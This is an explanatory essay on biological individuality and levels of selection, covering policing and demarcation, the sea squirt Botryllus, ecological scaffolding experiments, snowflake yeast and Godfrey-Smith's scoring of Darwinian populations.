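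Buss has to explain why all plants and many animals, including flatworms, have specialised tissues without an early germ line. The first animals had so few cells that selfish mutants would rarely have arisen before the animals reproduced, so Howe and colleagues think that reproductive cells probably first specialised because specialisation made the group of cells more productive. Conflict between cells may later have caused the germ line to separate earlier in development. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* offers a rival explanation, in which the early germ line evolved because it preserves healthy mitochondria.

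Clarke considers the argument over which mechanism has priority redundant, since both limit selection among cells, and for defining an individual this is right. Biologists can still ask which mechanism made more difference to the history of life. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) addresses this question by comparing 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. Lineages that separate the germ line early had more cell types for a given number of cells. A strict single-cell bottleneck was not associated with more cells or more cell types, although it was more common in lineages with an early germ line.

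The result weakly favours Buss. Animals account for most of the association, and the reconstruction of ancestry suggests that the early germ line arose only once in animals and once in algae, so there are few independent cases. The researchers also can't tell whether an early germ line helps by reducing conflict or by making development more flexible. In all the organisms compared, cells can reproduce only as part of the group. Every such group formed by cell division, so the study provides little evidence about how much likeness among cells mattered at the start.

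### When policing fails

In cancer, all three conditions for selection hold inside the body. A mutation frees a cell from the usual limits on its division, the cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants inherit the mutation. Further mutations may help some of them colonise other organs.

Clarke denies that ordinary cancer is an exception to the rule that bodies suppress selection among their cells. Children don't inherit a parent's tumour, so each cancerous lineage dies with the body it arose in. Howe and colleagues add that selection within a tumour is brief and that conditions there vary greatly from place to place and over time. Tumour cells can evolve simple adaptations, such as a greater ability to spread, but they don't have time to evolve anything as complex as an eye. The body's defences, by contrast, have evolved over many generations of organisms.

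Whether this answer is adequate depends on the period a biologist wants to predict. Someone studying human evolution over a thousand years can ignore selection inside tumours, except as a cause of death. But a doctor predicting whether a tumour will become resistant to a drug needs to consider that selection, because it happens within one patient's lifetime.

A few cancers have outlived the animals they came from. Dogs pass one to each other during mating, Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting, and others infect clams and related shellfish. In each case, the infectious agent is the living cancer cell. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes these cancers as Darwinian populations, collections of things able to evolve by natural selection. Their lineages have accumulated mutations and undergone selection over many generations, and some have adaptations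 for avoiding the defences of new hosts. A germ line doesn't protect against these cells, because they reach new hosts without passing through an egg or sperm. Clarke accepts transmissible cancers as exceptions, along with cancers of the germ line.

Some insects also evade policing. Workers of the Cape honey bee can lay eggs that other bees fail to remove, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. In two Asian species of honey bee, workers lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee queens eat their workers' eggs, and the workers sometimes kill the queen. Effective policing greatly reduces the average reward for selfishness, but a worker that evades it can still gain a large reward, so selection among workers may favour new ways of evading it.

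### The muscle cell

Clarke gives the human muscle cell as an example of something that is well policed, perhaps better than the person it belongs to, but is still not an individual. Its mitochondria come from one parent, and there is arguably less selection among its components than among the trillions of mutating cells in the body. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen hold that a group can have adaptations of its own only if selection within it has stopped completely. If meeting that condition were enough to make something an individual, the muscle cell might qualify more easily than the person.

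If a mutation made one muscle cell divide more than its neighbours, it would produce some extra muscle or perhaps a tumour. The cell's lineage would normally end when the person died, because children develop from germ-line cells.

Policing only removes the capacity of a thing's parts to undergo selection, so it can't give that capacity to the thing itself. The tumour cells of Tasmanian devils descend from ordinary body cells, but they can undergo selection because their lineages can outlive their hosts and compete to infect new ones. A muscle cell would belong to no comparable population even if its genes and mitochondria worked together without conflict.

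## What lets groups be selected against one another?

Suppose a brewer starts a hundred flasks of yeast from one pure strain, so selection has almost nothing to act on inside any flask. One flask is on a warmer shelf and grows faster, so the brewer uses it to start the next hundred. The new flasks do no better than the old ones, because the yeast was the same in all of them and the warm shelf isn't inherited. Selection among the flasks changes nothing, even though there is almost no selection within them and some leave more successors than others.

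Like the muscle cell, the flasks are well policed but cannot undergo selection themselves. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* also describes evolutionary transitions as cases where the old individuals, such as the ancestors of mitochondria, lost their own capacity to undergo selection.

*Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) adds that there must continue to be more than one group. If some groups outgrow the rest until only one is left, selection among groups ends because that group has no others to differ from. Selection among groups also fails if every cell that joins a group dies without successors. But groups don't need a method of reproduction as elaborate as an animal's. Coral colonies multiply when a storm breaks up a large one, and Clarke thinks a process this crude is enough to begin with.

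### Where the variation lies

Imagine a population of cells in which 20% are cheats, which use what other cells produce and contribute nothing. Score each cheat as 1 and each honest cell as 0, so that the average score is 0.2. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, measures how much the cells differ:

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

Now divide the cells into groups. If every group has 20% cheats, the groups are all alike and the whole variance of 0.16 lies within them. If each group instead grows from one cell chosen at random, a fifth of the groups contain only cheats and the rest contain none, so all the variance lies between groups, even though the population has the same mix of cells. If groups grow from n randomly chosen founders, each leaving equally many descendants, the variance between groups averages 0.16 ÷ n. With ten founders, 0.016 lies between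 groups and 0.144 within them.

Variance leads to selection only if the differences affect reproduction. In the earlier example of cells that release a digestive enzyme, a producer had one fewer offspring than a non-producer in the same group. But a group of only producers would average four more offspring per cell than a group with none. If the non-producers are treated as the cheats, the strength of selection within groups equals the variance within them, and the strength of selection between groups is four times the variance between them.

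| Founders of each group | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Selection within groups, for cheats | Selection between groups, against cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Even mixture | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Cheats become rarer when groups have fewer than five founders and more common when they have more. At five, the two levels of selection cancel out. So with ten random founders, the groups undergo some selection as wholes, but not enough to stop the cheats from spreading.

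These figures describe a single generation. As with the clumps of sticky cells, differences between groups matter little if the groups keep dissolving and their cells regroup at random. Clarke notes that the differences can still matter if something brings similar cells together each time.

### Where the differences come from

In the nineteenth century, August Weismann suggested that the biological purpose of sex, Clarke's main example of demarcation, is to supply heritable variation. A parent with two different versions of each of 20 independently inherited genes can make more than a million genetically different kinds of egg.

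However, sex can also hinder selection. Although it increases variation, it breaks up combinations of genes that work unusually well, so offspring can be less like a successful parent. A cloned aphid, by contrast, inherits all her mother's genes, including any such combination. Sex is therefore more clearly a demarcation mechanism when genes affect fitness separately than when fitness depends on particular combinations.

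Mutation is the universal, if unsteady, source of variation, and it doesn't favour any one level of selection. A mutation in a gut cell makes an aphid's cells differ from one another, while a mutation in an egg makes the whole aphid differ from other aphids. Mutation contributes to selection among animals only because something else, such as growth from a single egg, spreads the change through a whole body and passes it on.

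Many plants also produce offspring with extra sets of chromosomes, a change called polyploidy. *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* counts this as demarcation because the offspring's chromosome number differs from the parent's. Polyploidy can also keep the new type separate, since crosses between plants with two sets of chromosomes and plants with four usually produce largely sterile offspring. Bacteria can acquire new genes from other bacteria without reproducing, which Clarke counts as another source of difference.

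Inherited microbes, such as the *Buchnera* strains that aphids get from their mothers, can add differences without any change to the host's own genes. They also show that different mechanisms can mark out different groups. A baby's immune system tolerates bacteria acquired from its mother at birth, which may help that system to develop, but the bottleneck excludes them because they didn't grow from the fertilised egg. On Clarke's permissive view, something belongs to an individual if at least one mechanism gives it some capacity to be selected along with the rest. This settles what counts as a member, but it makes a person's boundary vary slightly with the trait a biologist is studying.

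### Keeping groups apart

A physical boundary stops parts from moving between groups. This creates no new variation, but it keeps members of one group more alike than members of different groups. Clarke suggests that the cell wall may have had this effect very early in the history of life, when it enclosed previously independent chromosomes or fragments of RNA.

The example of the cheats shows how much a boundary can increase the differences between groups. If each new group still has ten founders, but all ten now come from the same old group, some lines of groups will lose their cheats by chance and others will lose their honest cells. If selection and mutation are too weak to matter, the variance within groups shrinks by a tenth at each founding. By the seventh founding, more than half of the variance of 0.16 lies between groups. A leaky boundary would slow this down or stop it, because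 migrants make the groups more alike.

Aggression can separate insect colonies much as skin separates organisms. If workers attack strangers, few insects move between neighbouring colonies, and a colony keeps most of the benefit of its workers' labour. Clarke calls this a virtual boundary, which the insects maintain through hormones and behaviour. She says only that aggression might demarcate colonies. This caution is sensible, because fighting does not create selection among colonies that are all alike, and it could weaken selection if it killed colonies regardless of their heritable traits.

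### Rejection in a sea squirt

The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* is a small marine animal that lives in colonies on rocks and other surfaces. A colony starts when a larva settles, changes into an adult and begins to bud. Each week the colony replaces its members with new, genetically identical ones, all connected by shared blood vessels. Colonies often grow so densely that they touch one another.

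When two colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* meet, the blunt tips of their blood vessels touch first, and blood cells called morula cells gather there. Whether the colonies fuse depends on a single region of DNA, the *fuhc*. Each colony carries two copies of it, and De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena (2025), in *Histocompatibility in Botryllus schlosseri and the origins of adaptive immunity*, report that most populations contain more than 300 versions. If the two colonies have at least one version in common, their vessels join and blood flows between them. If they have none in common, the vessels leak, the morula cells release their contents, and a dark scar forms that blocks the connection. A colony can fuse with one neighbour while rejecting another.

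Under these rules, fusion happens mainly between relatives. If a population had 300 equally common versions, two unrelated colonies would match only about 1.3% of the time. A parent and its offspring always match, and so do three quarters of full siblings if their parents carry four different versions between them.

Each week, the stem cells that produce eggs and sperm travel through the blood to settle in new buds. Fusion is dangerous because it lets them settle in the partner's buds too. Fentress and De Tomaso (2023), in *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition*, let pairs of laboratory colonies fuse, waited at least six weekly cycles, and then tested the DNA of ten testes. In 15% of the pairs, all the testes came from one colony, and the same colony won when they repeated the pairing. Such a takeover can last for years, even if the colonies are cut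 apart. When the stem cells are evenly matched, both colonies contribute.

In breeding tests, *Botryllus* colonies that researchers separated after a few days of fusion kept producing some offspring with their former partner's colour genes, according to *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates*. The researchers recorded such offspring for 15 weekly generations, and in a few cases all of a colony's offspring were the partner's. *Botryllus schlosseri as a Unique Colonial Chordate Model* reports that the bodies of both partners can survive side by side for a long time. A biologist who identified colonies by their bodies would therefore credit many offspring to the wrong parent.

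A colony that rejects its neighbour keeps its own line of descent, so its traits and its reproductive success stay linked. This is why Clarke counts rejection as demarcation. De Tomaso and Rodriguez-Valbuena argue that losing the germ line is evolutionarily as bad as death, and that this danger maintains the great variety of *fuhc* versions. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. They show that takeovers happen and that the ability to win is heritable, but the 15% comes from only three winning pairs of laboratory strains, so the rate in the sea could differ. *From seabed to sickbed* lists indifference and growing away from the neighbour as other responses to contact, and sometimes one partner's body disappears after fusion.

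### Gains at one level, losses at another

Fentress and De Tomaso found that stem cells from winning colonies migrate faster and in larger clusters than those from losing colonies. This helps explain Clarke's claim that demarcation at one level works against policing at the level above. Mobility and heritable differences in competitive ability let a line of stem cells spread from colony to colony, so the line can undergo selection in its own right. They also mean that the fused colony contains competing parts. Similarly, *Buchnera* makes aphids more selectable and therefore makes the clone they belong to less of an individual.

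The opposition is exact only when the total variation is fixed, as it was with the cheats, where any variance lost at one level appeared at the other. A new mutation adds to the total. When an aphid acquires a useful mutation and leaves more daughters, the insects in her clone begin to differ from one another, but the clone also begins to differ from other clones, so selection can become stronger at both levels. Demarcation among the parts therefore reliably works against policing of the whole, but it doesn't always reduce how much selection the whole can undergo.

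### One mechanism, two effects

Growth from a single founder is both a policing mechanism and a demarcation mechanism, because it removes the variance within groups and leaves variance only between them. Rejection in *Botryllus* is also both, because it keeps foreign stem cells from competing inside a colony and keeps the colony's line of descent separate from its neighbour's.

Clarke's own lists of policing and demarcation mechanisms overlap. In 2013 she gave boundaries as an example of demarcation and suggested colony aggression as another. In 2014 she listed both as ways of producing "fitness alignment", the tendency of a group's members to succeed or fail together, which she treated as the effect of policing. The lists are compatible if "policing" and "demarcation" refer to effects, because a boundary can have both, but they would be hard to reconcile if each mechanism had to belong to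 only one category.

Sterner (2015), in *Pathways to pluralism about biological individuality*, accepts that one mechanism can both police and demarcate. The two effects are still different, since either can occur without the other. Egg-eating by honey bee workers limits selection among workers but doesn't make colonies differ from one another. If every group had 20% cheats and policing made all cells leave the same number of offspring, there would be no selection within or between groups. Conversely, a mutation in an egg can make one animal differ from its rivals without reducing competition among the cells inside any of them.

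Sterner objects that this division by effects leaves out distinctions biologists need. In one of his examples, the cells of a group compete in a few winner-take-all contests. Most of the cells leave no descendants in the long run, as in a body with a germ line, but here they compete fiercely. Clarke can answer that the contest isn't policing if heritable differences decide who wins, and a stem-cell takeover in *Botryllus* is a real case of this. But to give that answer, a biologist must first know how the cells came to leave no descendants.

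His other complaint is harder to answer. Clarke's two categories describe how a mechanism affects selection, but don't separately cover how it affects other mechanisms. When a honey bee queen mates with many males, her workers become more genetically varied, which gives selection within the colony more to act on. But if the relatedness explanation of egg-eating is right, multiple mating also favours workers that destroy one another's eggs, which reduces selection within the colony. Similarly, growth from a single founder can't create differences between groups unless mutation has already made the founders differ. The same mechanism can therefore have different effects in different species, and a biologist can't classify it as policing, demarcation or both without knowing which other mechanisms are present.

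## Can the conditions for individuality be imposed from outside?

A storm that breaks up a coral colony gives it a way to reproduce, but the storm is not part of the coral. The stickiness that holds Clarke's clumps together, by contrast, is a trait of the cells themselves. Clarke accepts both as beginnings of individuality and leaves open whether the mechanisms that make something an individual must belong to it or can come from its surroundings. Outside conditions count as scaffolding when they provide the reproduction or separation that a thing cannot provide for itself.

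Scaffolding is another way selection among groups could begin. Clarke's own account starts with a lucky mutation for stickiness, but on the scaffolding view the environment can bring about the first stage without one.

### Patches and dispersal

Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, model a world in which food comes in separate patches. One cell lands in each patch. Its descendants eat the food and start to die off when it runs low. After a fixed time, T, wind, a tide or something similar carries cells to fresh patches. Each new patch gets one founder, drawn at random from all the living cells, so a patch with twice as many survivors founds about twice as many new patches. Cells never move between patches at any other time.

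This arrangement gives the patches all three of Lewontin's conditions. The gaps between patches keep groups distinct, so they can differ. Dispersal lets some groups found more successors than others, and single founders make new groups resemble the old ones. The cells don't have to stick together, send signals or recognise relatives.

Let x be the quantity of cells in a patch and y the food left, both as shares of the initial food. If β is the cells' growth rate and a cell lives for one unit of time on average, then

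dx/dt = (βy − 1)x

dy/dt = −βxy

The population grows as long as βy is greater than 1. With a growth rate of 1.8, it peaks when 56% of the food is left, which takes 16.5 units of time in the simulations. Faster-growing cells reach a higher peak sooner and then die off faster.

The outcome therefore depends on T. At T = 10 food is still plentiful, and a patch whose founder has a growth rate of 2 holds about seven times as many cells as one whose founder has a rate of 1.8. Selection favours fast growth both within patches and between them. By T = 30 the fast growers have eaten their food and mostly died. Faster mutants still outgrow their neighbours inside every patch, but patches of slower cells have more survivors to send out. Black and colleagues ran this version 50 times, each for 200 rounds of dispersal. The average growth rate fell, and the number of cells alive at dispersal rose.

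So selection can act on groups that have no adaptations for group life, and it can outweigh selection inside them. But Black and colleagues deny that the patches are organisms, because the groups of cells would immediately lose their capacity to undergo selection without the separate patches and the dispersal. They also don't treat slow growth as an adaptation of the patch, since changes in the cells' growth rate fully explain the result.

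A second version of the model adds sterile cells, which eat but can neither divide nor disperse. When these cells did nothing useful, the others evolved to stop making them. When they helped other cells to disperse, and dispersal came late, the chance of producing a sterile cell at each division settled at about 8%. This resembles the division between body and germ line. However, the researchers built this benefit into the model and made it large. Sterile cells amounting to 1% of the initial food would triple a patch's chance of sending out a founder. The model shows that a scaffold can reward a division of labour, but not that useful sterile cells are likely to arise.

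### Cheats as a germ line

The idea came partly from a picture of reeds in a pond. Bacteria form a floating mat around each reed, and when one mat sinks, cells from another can take over the empty reed. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) replaced the reeds with glass vials of still broth.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* soon uses up the oxygen in such a vial. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so "smooth" mutants that don't make it spread through the mat until it collapses. But the smooth mutants might also found a new mat if some of their descendants mutate back to making glue.

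The researchers built a life cycle around this possibility. Each mat grew from a single wrinkly type and had to stay intact for six days and produce some smooth cells. Only the smooth cells went into the next vial, where they had three days to produce wrinkly cells again. The most common wrinkly type then founded the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth cycle, mostly because the mats produced too few smooth cells in time.

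For the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same population, so successful lines could reproduce. After ten cycles, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors did in competition with a marked strain, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.039). There is stronger evidence that their mats contained fewer cells (p = 0.003).

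Hammerschmidt and colleagues conclude that the fitness of lines had become "decoupled" from the fitness of cells. The word can mislead, because a cell's descendants last only as long as their line does. Black and colleagues explain the same pattern as a difference between short-term and long-term success. Three of the four experimenters later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), whose full title refers to the limits of the decoupling metaphor.

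The fittest line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in *mutS*, a DNA-repair gene, made copying errors common in a run of seven identical DNA letters. That run lies in a gene that controls glue production, so gaining or losing a letter stopped production, and a later error could restart it. When the researchers restored the repair gene, the line became much worse at completing the cycle.

A control experiment used the same vials and replacement of failed lines, but passed on only wrinkly cells. The lines improved here too, but improvement in their cells explained it. The mats also became less likely to produce cheats. Separate vials, a bottleneck and selection among lines were therefore not enough to produce the switch or to separate the success of lines from the success of cells. Both required a two-stage life cycle, which the experimenters had also imposed.

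In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued the winning line for ten more cycles, alongside a version with *mutS* repaired. In ordinary vials, lines with the switch rarely died out, whereas lines without it often did. Both did worse in wider vials, where 40 of 96 mats collapsed in the first cycle, compared with 3 of 96 in ordinary vials. The wide-vial lines without the switch would all have died out by the third cycle if a mutation in another repair gene, *mutL*, had not made switching reliable again.

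The switch is part of the bacteria, but the researchers still supplied the vials, picked the founders and replaced dead lines, and neither experiment tested what would happen without this support. The closest thing to a test was unplanned: so few of the switching lines died in ordinary vials that there was little selection among lines. After the third cycle, their performance got worse. Doulcier and colleagues think that selection within lines was probably eroding the traits that had helped the lines survive. If so, the bacteria had an internal mechanism but still needed the scaffold to maintain it.

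### Snowflake yeast

In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues selected brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, for sinking quickly. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure with a dairy yeast. Each day the researchers let the culture stand for seven minutes and transferred only the bottom 6.7% to fresh food. Clusters sink faster than single cells. By the tenth round, after about 70 generations, clusters had evolved in all ten populations. *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity* reports that over 19 days, brewer's yeast became multicellular with this treatment but never without it.

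Brewer's yeast needs only one mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, to form clusters. Daughter cells then stay attached to their mothers, producing a branching "snowflake". As a snowflake grows, its cells push against one another until a piece breaks off and becomes a new snowflake. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that the cluster's branching structure makes each piece pass through a single-cell genetic bottleneck. The cells in a snowflake are therefore usually clones, even though snowflakes have no special defence against cheats.

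The experimenters made it advantageous to be large, but the yeast formed groups that reproduced and passed through a bottleneck on their own. This is almost the reverse of the *Pseudomonas* experiment, and the difference seems to matter. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (Pentz, MacGillivray et al., 2023) compared snowflake yeast with "floc" yeast, whose groups form when separate cells stick together. Under selection for settling, floc yeast gained nearly all its extra fitness from faster growth, while snowflake yeast gained mainly from traits that helped the group. How the groups formed therefore affected whether the same outside pressure favoured better cells or better groups.

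Snowflake yeast don't always stay multicellular once conditions change. When Rebolleda-Gómez and Travisano (2018) grew them where food was local and cells could not spread far, all the strains quickly evolved a mainly single-celled life cycle. The change was more gradual in well-mixed cultures. In *Adaptation, chance, and history in experimental evolutionary reversals to unicellularity*, the same researchers selected strongly against multicellularity, a harsher test than simply ending the selection for settling, and every line returned to single cells.

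Other organisms have kept their group traits. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, algae exposed to predators evolved multicellular clusters in two of five populations, and the strains stayed multicellular during four years without predators. In *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity*, the clusters at first depended on an experimenter to break them up and move the pieces, but an evolved strain later produced new clusters without that help when it had access to fresh food.

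### Hens selected by the cage

A hen can lay more eggs by bullying her cagemates, so a farmer who breeds from the best layers may end up with more aggressive birds. In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he instead housed the daughters of each cock together and bred from the cages that did best as groups. Within a few generations, the share of hens that died each year fell from 68% to about 9%, and the eggs laid per hen housed rose from 91 to 237.

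Muir supplied almost everything that made the cages units of selection. He kept the groups apart with bars, filled each cage with relatives, and decided which cages would have successors. The hens evolved a greater ability to live together. A trait that evolves this way, through selection among groups, can outlast the groups. Each hen inherits the change in her own genes, so it should remain if someone opens the cages, but the groups would dissolve because a cage of hens has no way to found another.

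### When a trait outlasts its scaffold

Biologists who study scaffolding call it "endogenisation" when a group comes to manage without its scaffold. Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, show how a scaffolded trait might persist. Each cell in their model either divides or leaves for an empty patch. The evolving trait, θ, is both the probability that a cell divides when it is alone and the probability that it leaves when other cells are present. At θ = 0.5, a cell is equally likely to divide or leave whether or not it is alone. At θ = 1, it always divides when alone and always leaves when other cells are present.

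In large patches, with 100 units of food, θ settles at about 0.41. Cells would do better at 1, but a population that changes by small steps can't get there because cells do worst around 0.66. In small patches, with 20 units, this dip disappears and the population climbs towards 1. If the patches then become large again, θ stays high as long as the population has already passed the dip. Otherwise, θ may fall back. When cells can't sense one another, θ has only one stable value for each patch size, so it follows the food supply.

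The model helps explain persistence without a scaffold, but it does not yet show how bodies became independent of one. Its patches change size but never disappear. Groups in the main version contain only one or two cells at a time, and the effect tends to vanish when they contain many. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* offers a different route, in which mutations that help cells in groups but harm them when alone can accumulate, so that cells do steadily worse if they return to living alone.

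Some scaffolded traits remain fragile. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* models altruism in microbes. In the model, altruistic cells take over only when nutrients are very scarce and groups disperse. A sharp rise in the food supply would let selfish mutants replace them.

### Already individuals, or not yet?

Doulcier and colleagues (2025) write that the mats become "units of selection in their own right", even though reeds still keep them apart. Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues set a stricter test for individuality in *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024). They think a new kind of individual has evolved only if something hinders its parts from returning to independent life once the scaffold is gone. Guilhem Doulcier and Paul Rainey worked on both papers. The two statements are compatible if a unit of selection need not be an individual, but Clarke assumes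 that anything able to undergo selection at its own level is an individual.

Clarke's argument from prediction supports counting scaffolded groups as individuals now. A biologist who watched only the competition inside patches at T = 30 would wrongly expect cells to grow faster and faster. Demanding complete independence from the surroundings would also be too strict. Viruses reproduce only with a host cell's machinery, and Bourrat and colleagues point out that neither partner in a lichen can live alone where lichens grow. The line between inside and outside can also blur. Bourrat and colleagues imagine cells that make their own scaffold when their waste builds up around them and traps them in a patch. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* likewise allows that a composite of humans and AI could reproduce through its own features or with the help of outside scaffolds.

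The location of a mechanism still matters, because selection among mats can improve only what mats pass on. It can improve a genetic switch, which mats inherit, but not the spacing of the reeds. A group that relies entirely on a fixed scaffold can adapt to it but can't evolve a better one. Clarke's account of how sticky clumps could gradually acquire a germ line depends on mechanisms that groups inherit and selection can refine.

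Removing the scaffold is a useful test of this kind of independence, but a poor way to define an individual. Hens could keep their gentler behaviour after leaving the cages, although the groups in the cages never came close to being individuals. Snowflake yeast returned to single-celled life, although it had supplied its own bottleneck and way of reproducing. Several lineages of fungi have done the same in nature, and it would be odd to conclude that their multicellular ancestors were never individuals. On Clarke's functional definition, a scaffolded group can be an individual to some degree for as long as the scaffold gives it the capacity for selection. A biologist who uses that capacity to make a forecast also has to predict how long the scaffold will last.

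## How are collectives ranked as clear or marginal cases?

Clarke's ratio places every group on a single scale, but a biologist can calculate it only after measuring selection within and between groups. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, instead scores several features of each case separately. He begins with Darwinian populations, which are collections of things that can evolve by natural selection. He calls the clearest cases "paradigm" populations, in which selection can build complex new structures, and the weakest cases "marginal".

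O'Connor (2012), in a review of Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains why Godfrey-Smith wanted more than a list of conditions like Lewontin's. Such a list is meant to cover every real case of natural selection and describe a mechanism that readers can easily follow, but unusual cases make it hard to do both. Scores let a biologist include the unusual cases without treating them as typical.

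### Five features of a population

Godfrey-Smith calls his list of relevant features "obviously incomplete", but it includes these five.

| Feature | What it measures | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity of heredity | How closely offspring resemble their parents | Copying errors destroy improvements faster than selection can accumulate them |
| V, abundance of variation | How much the members differ | Selection has little to act on |
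| α, competition | How far one member's reproduction reduces another's | Successful types do not displace the rest |
| C, continuity | How far similar members have similar fitness | The population gets stuck, because small changes rarely lead to steady improvement |
| S, intrinsic character | How far success depends on members' own traits rather than their circumstances | Accidents decide which members reproduce |

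The brewer's flasks of yeast had very low V, since they all came from one pure strain, and low S, since the only flask that succeeded did so because it sat on a warm shelf.

Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria shows what α adds. Suppose a flask starts with 100 cells of each strain, one dividing every 20 minutes and the other every 30. If food is plentiful, the flask holds 6,400 fast cells and 1,600 slow ones after two hours, and the slow strain has grown exactly as much as it would have alone. If the flask has room for only 200 cells, the same proportions give 160 fast cells and 40 slow ones. Selection changes the proportions equally in both cases, but the fast strain's success makes the slow strain shrink only when room is limited.

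Biologists often picture C as the smoothness of a landscape in which height stands for fitness and a population climbs by small steps. A landscape with low C has many dips, and even one can stop a population from reaching the best strategy, as happened in the model of cells that divide or leave for new patches.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Burian 2010), another review of the book, illustrates S with twins, one of whom dies in a lightning strike while the other has many children. Change that results from accidents like this is called drift. Godfrey-Smith thinks textbooks are wrong to present drift as a force opposed to selection, as they often do. A population with high H but low C and S undergoes extreme drift, and selection gradually takes over as C and S rise, so he needs no second force to explain the difference.

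### Scoring a population

Each of these features is hard to reduce to one number. O'Connor points out that some traits in a population may be far more heritable than others, and that in sexual species a trait can disappear for a generation and then return. It is unclear whether a biologist should average H over all the traits or report the highest and lowest values. Godfrey-Smith deals with this by giving up precision and scoring each feature as high, intermediate or low, or perhaps just high or low. He calls the whole scheme a "heuristic device".

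O'Connor doubts that rough scores are enough. In one population, every small change in a trait might have a moderate effect on fitness. In another, half of the possible changes might have no effect while the other half cause large jumps. Both could have the same average C, but selection could steadily improve the first, while the second would drift in the flat region and get stuck in the rugged one. Extra numbers would distinguish the two cases, but adding enough of them would remove the simplicity that makes the scheme useful. So the scores can help explain why a population is marginal, but they are too crude to predict how fast it will evolve.

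The score for α also depends on which things the biologist includes in the population. An owl and a colony of wasps may need the same hollow tree, so one can reduce the other's reproduction, but it would be odd to put them in one population. Matthewson, in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), agrees with Godfrey-Smith that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of paradigm populations and adds an element from the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of exchangeability. Organisms are ecologically exchangeable if they could take one another's place in the environment, as two owls could but an owl and a wasp could not. This addition helps because α alone doesn't distinguish competitors within a population from those outside it. It probably won't give every population a sharp boundary, since organisms can be more or less able to replace one another.

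### Three kinds of reproducer

A biologist must know which things are whose offspring to assign any of the five scores. *Individuals* distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing. A collective reproducer, such as an animal made of cells, has parts that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on machinery outside it. These categories can overlap, and the bacterial mats in the vial experiments, for example, were collective reproducers that also depended on scaffolding.

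Godfrey-Smith has a permissive view of what counts as reproduction. A strawberry plant sends out runners that grow into new plants, and botanists disagree about whether this is reproduction or growth. He argues that if the new plants vary, pass on their distinctive traits and differ in how many runners they produce, they can evolve by natural selection, even if making runners is only a "reproduction-like" process.

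The offspring need not contain any of the parent's matter either. A retrovirus such as HIV causes an infected cell to copy the virus's genes into the cell's DNA and later build new virus particles from the cell's materials. The philosopher James Griesemer requires offspring to be made partly from their parents' matter, but Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement because retroviruses clearly evolve.

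*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews with replies, includes a thought experiment by Dennett. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced, a computer mixes the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into a human egg. Dennett and Godfrey-Smith agree that the baby, Hal, is Herb and Alice's child. Dennett concludes that inheritance is a transmission of information, whereas Godfrey-Smith concludes only that a computer can help to recreate a structure in a new generation. Their agreement about Hal matters more for ranking populations, because it means that H can be high even when nothing physical passes from parent to offspring.

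### Scoring collectives

Godfrey-Smith scores collective reproducers on three further features.

- B, bottleneck, measures how far the collective narrows at the start of each generation. (It has nothing to do with the B in Clarke's ratio.)
- G, reproductive specialisation, measures how far some parts reproduce the whole while others only maintain it.
- I, integration, covers division of labour, the parts' dependence on one another and the upkeep of a boundary.

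A bottleneck limits competition among the parts. Godfrey-Smith also values it because it restarts development, so a small mutation in the first cell can affect the whole body that grows from it. A bottleneck alone is not enough for reproduction, however. Many insects lose most of their cells during metamorphosis, but each larva becomes at most one adult, so metamorphosis does not increase their number.

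The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Biological Individuals* lists the score of 0, ½ or 1 for each feature in Godfrey-Smith's diagram. *Gonium* and *Volvox* are related green algae that live in colonies.

| Collective | B | G | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Volvox carteri* | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Oak grown from an acorn | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Aspen trunk grown from a root | ½ | ½ | 1 |
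| *Gonium* | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Slime mould | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Sponge | 0 | 0 | ½ |
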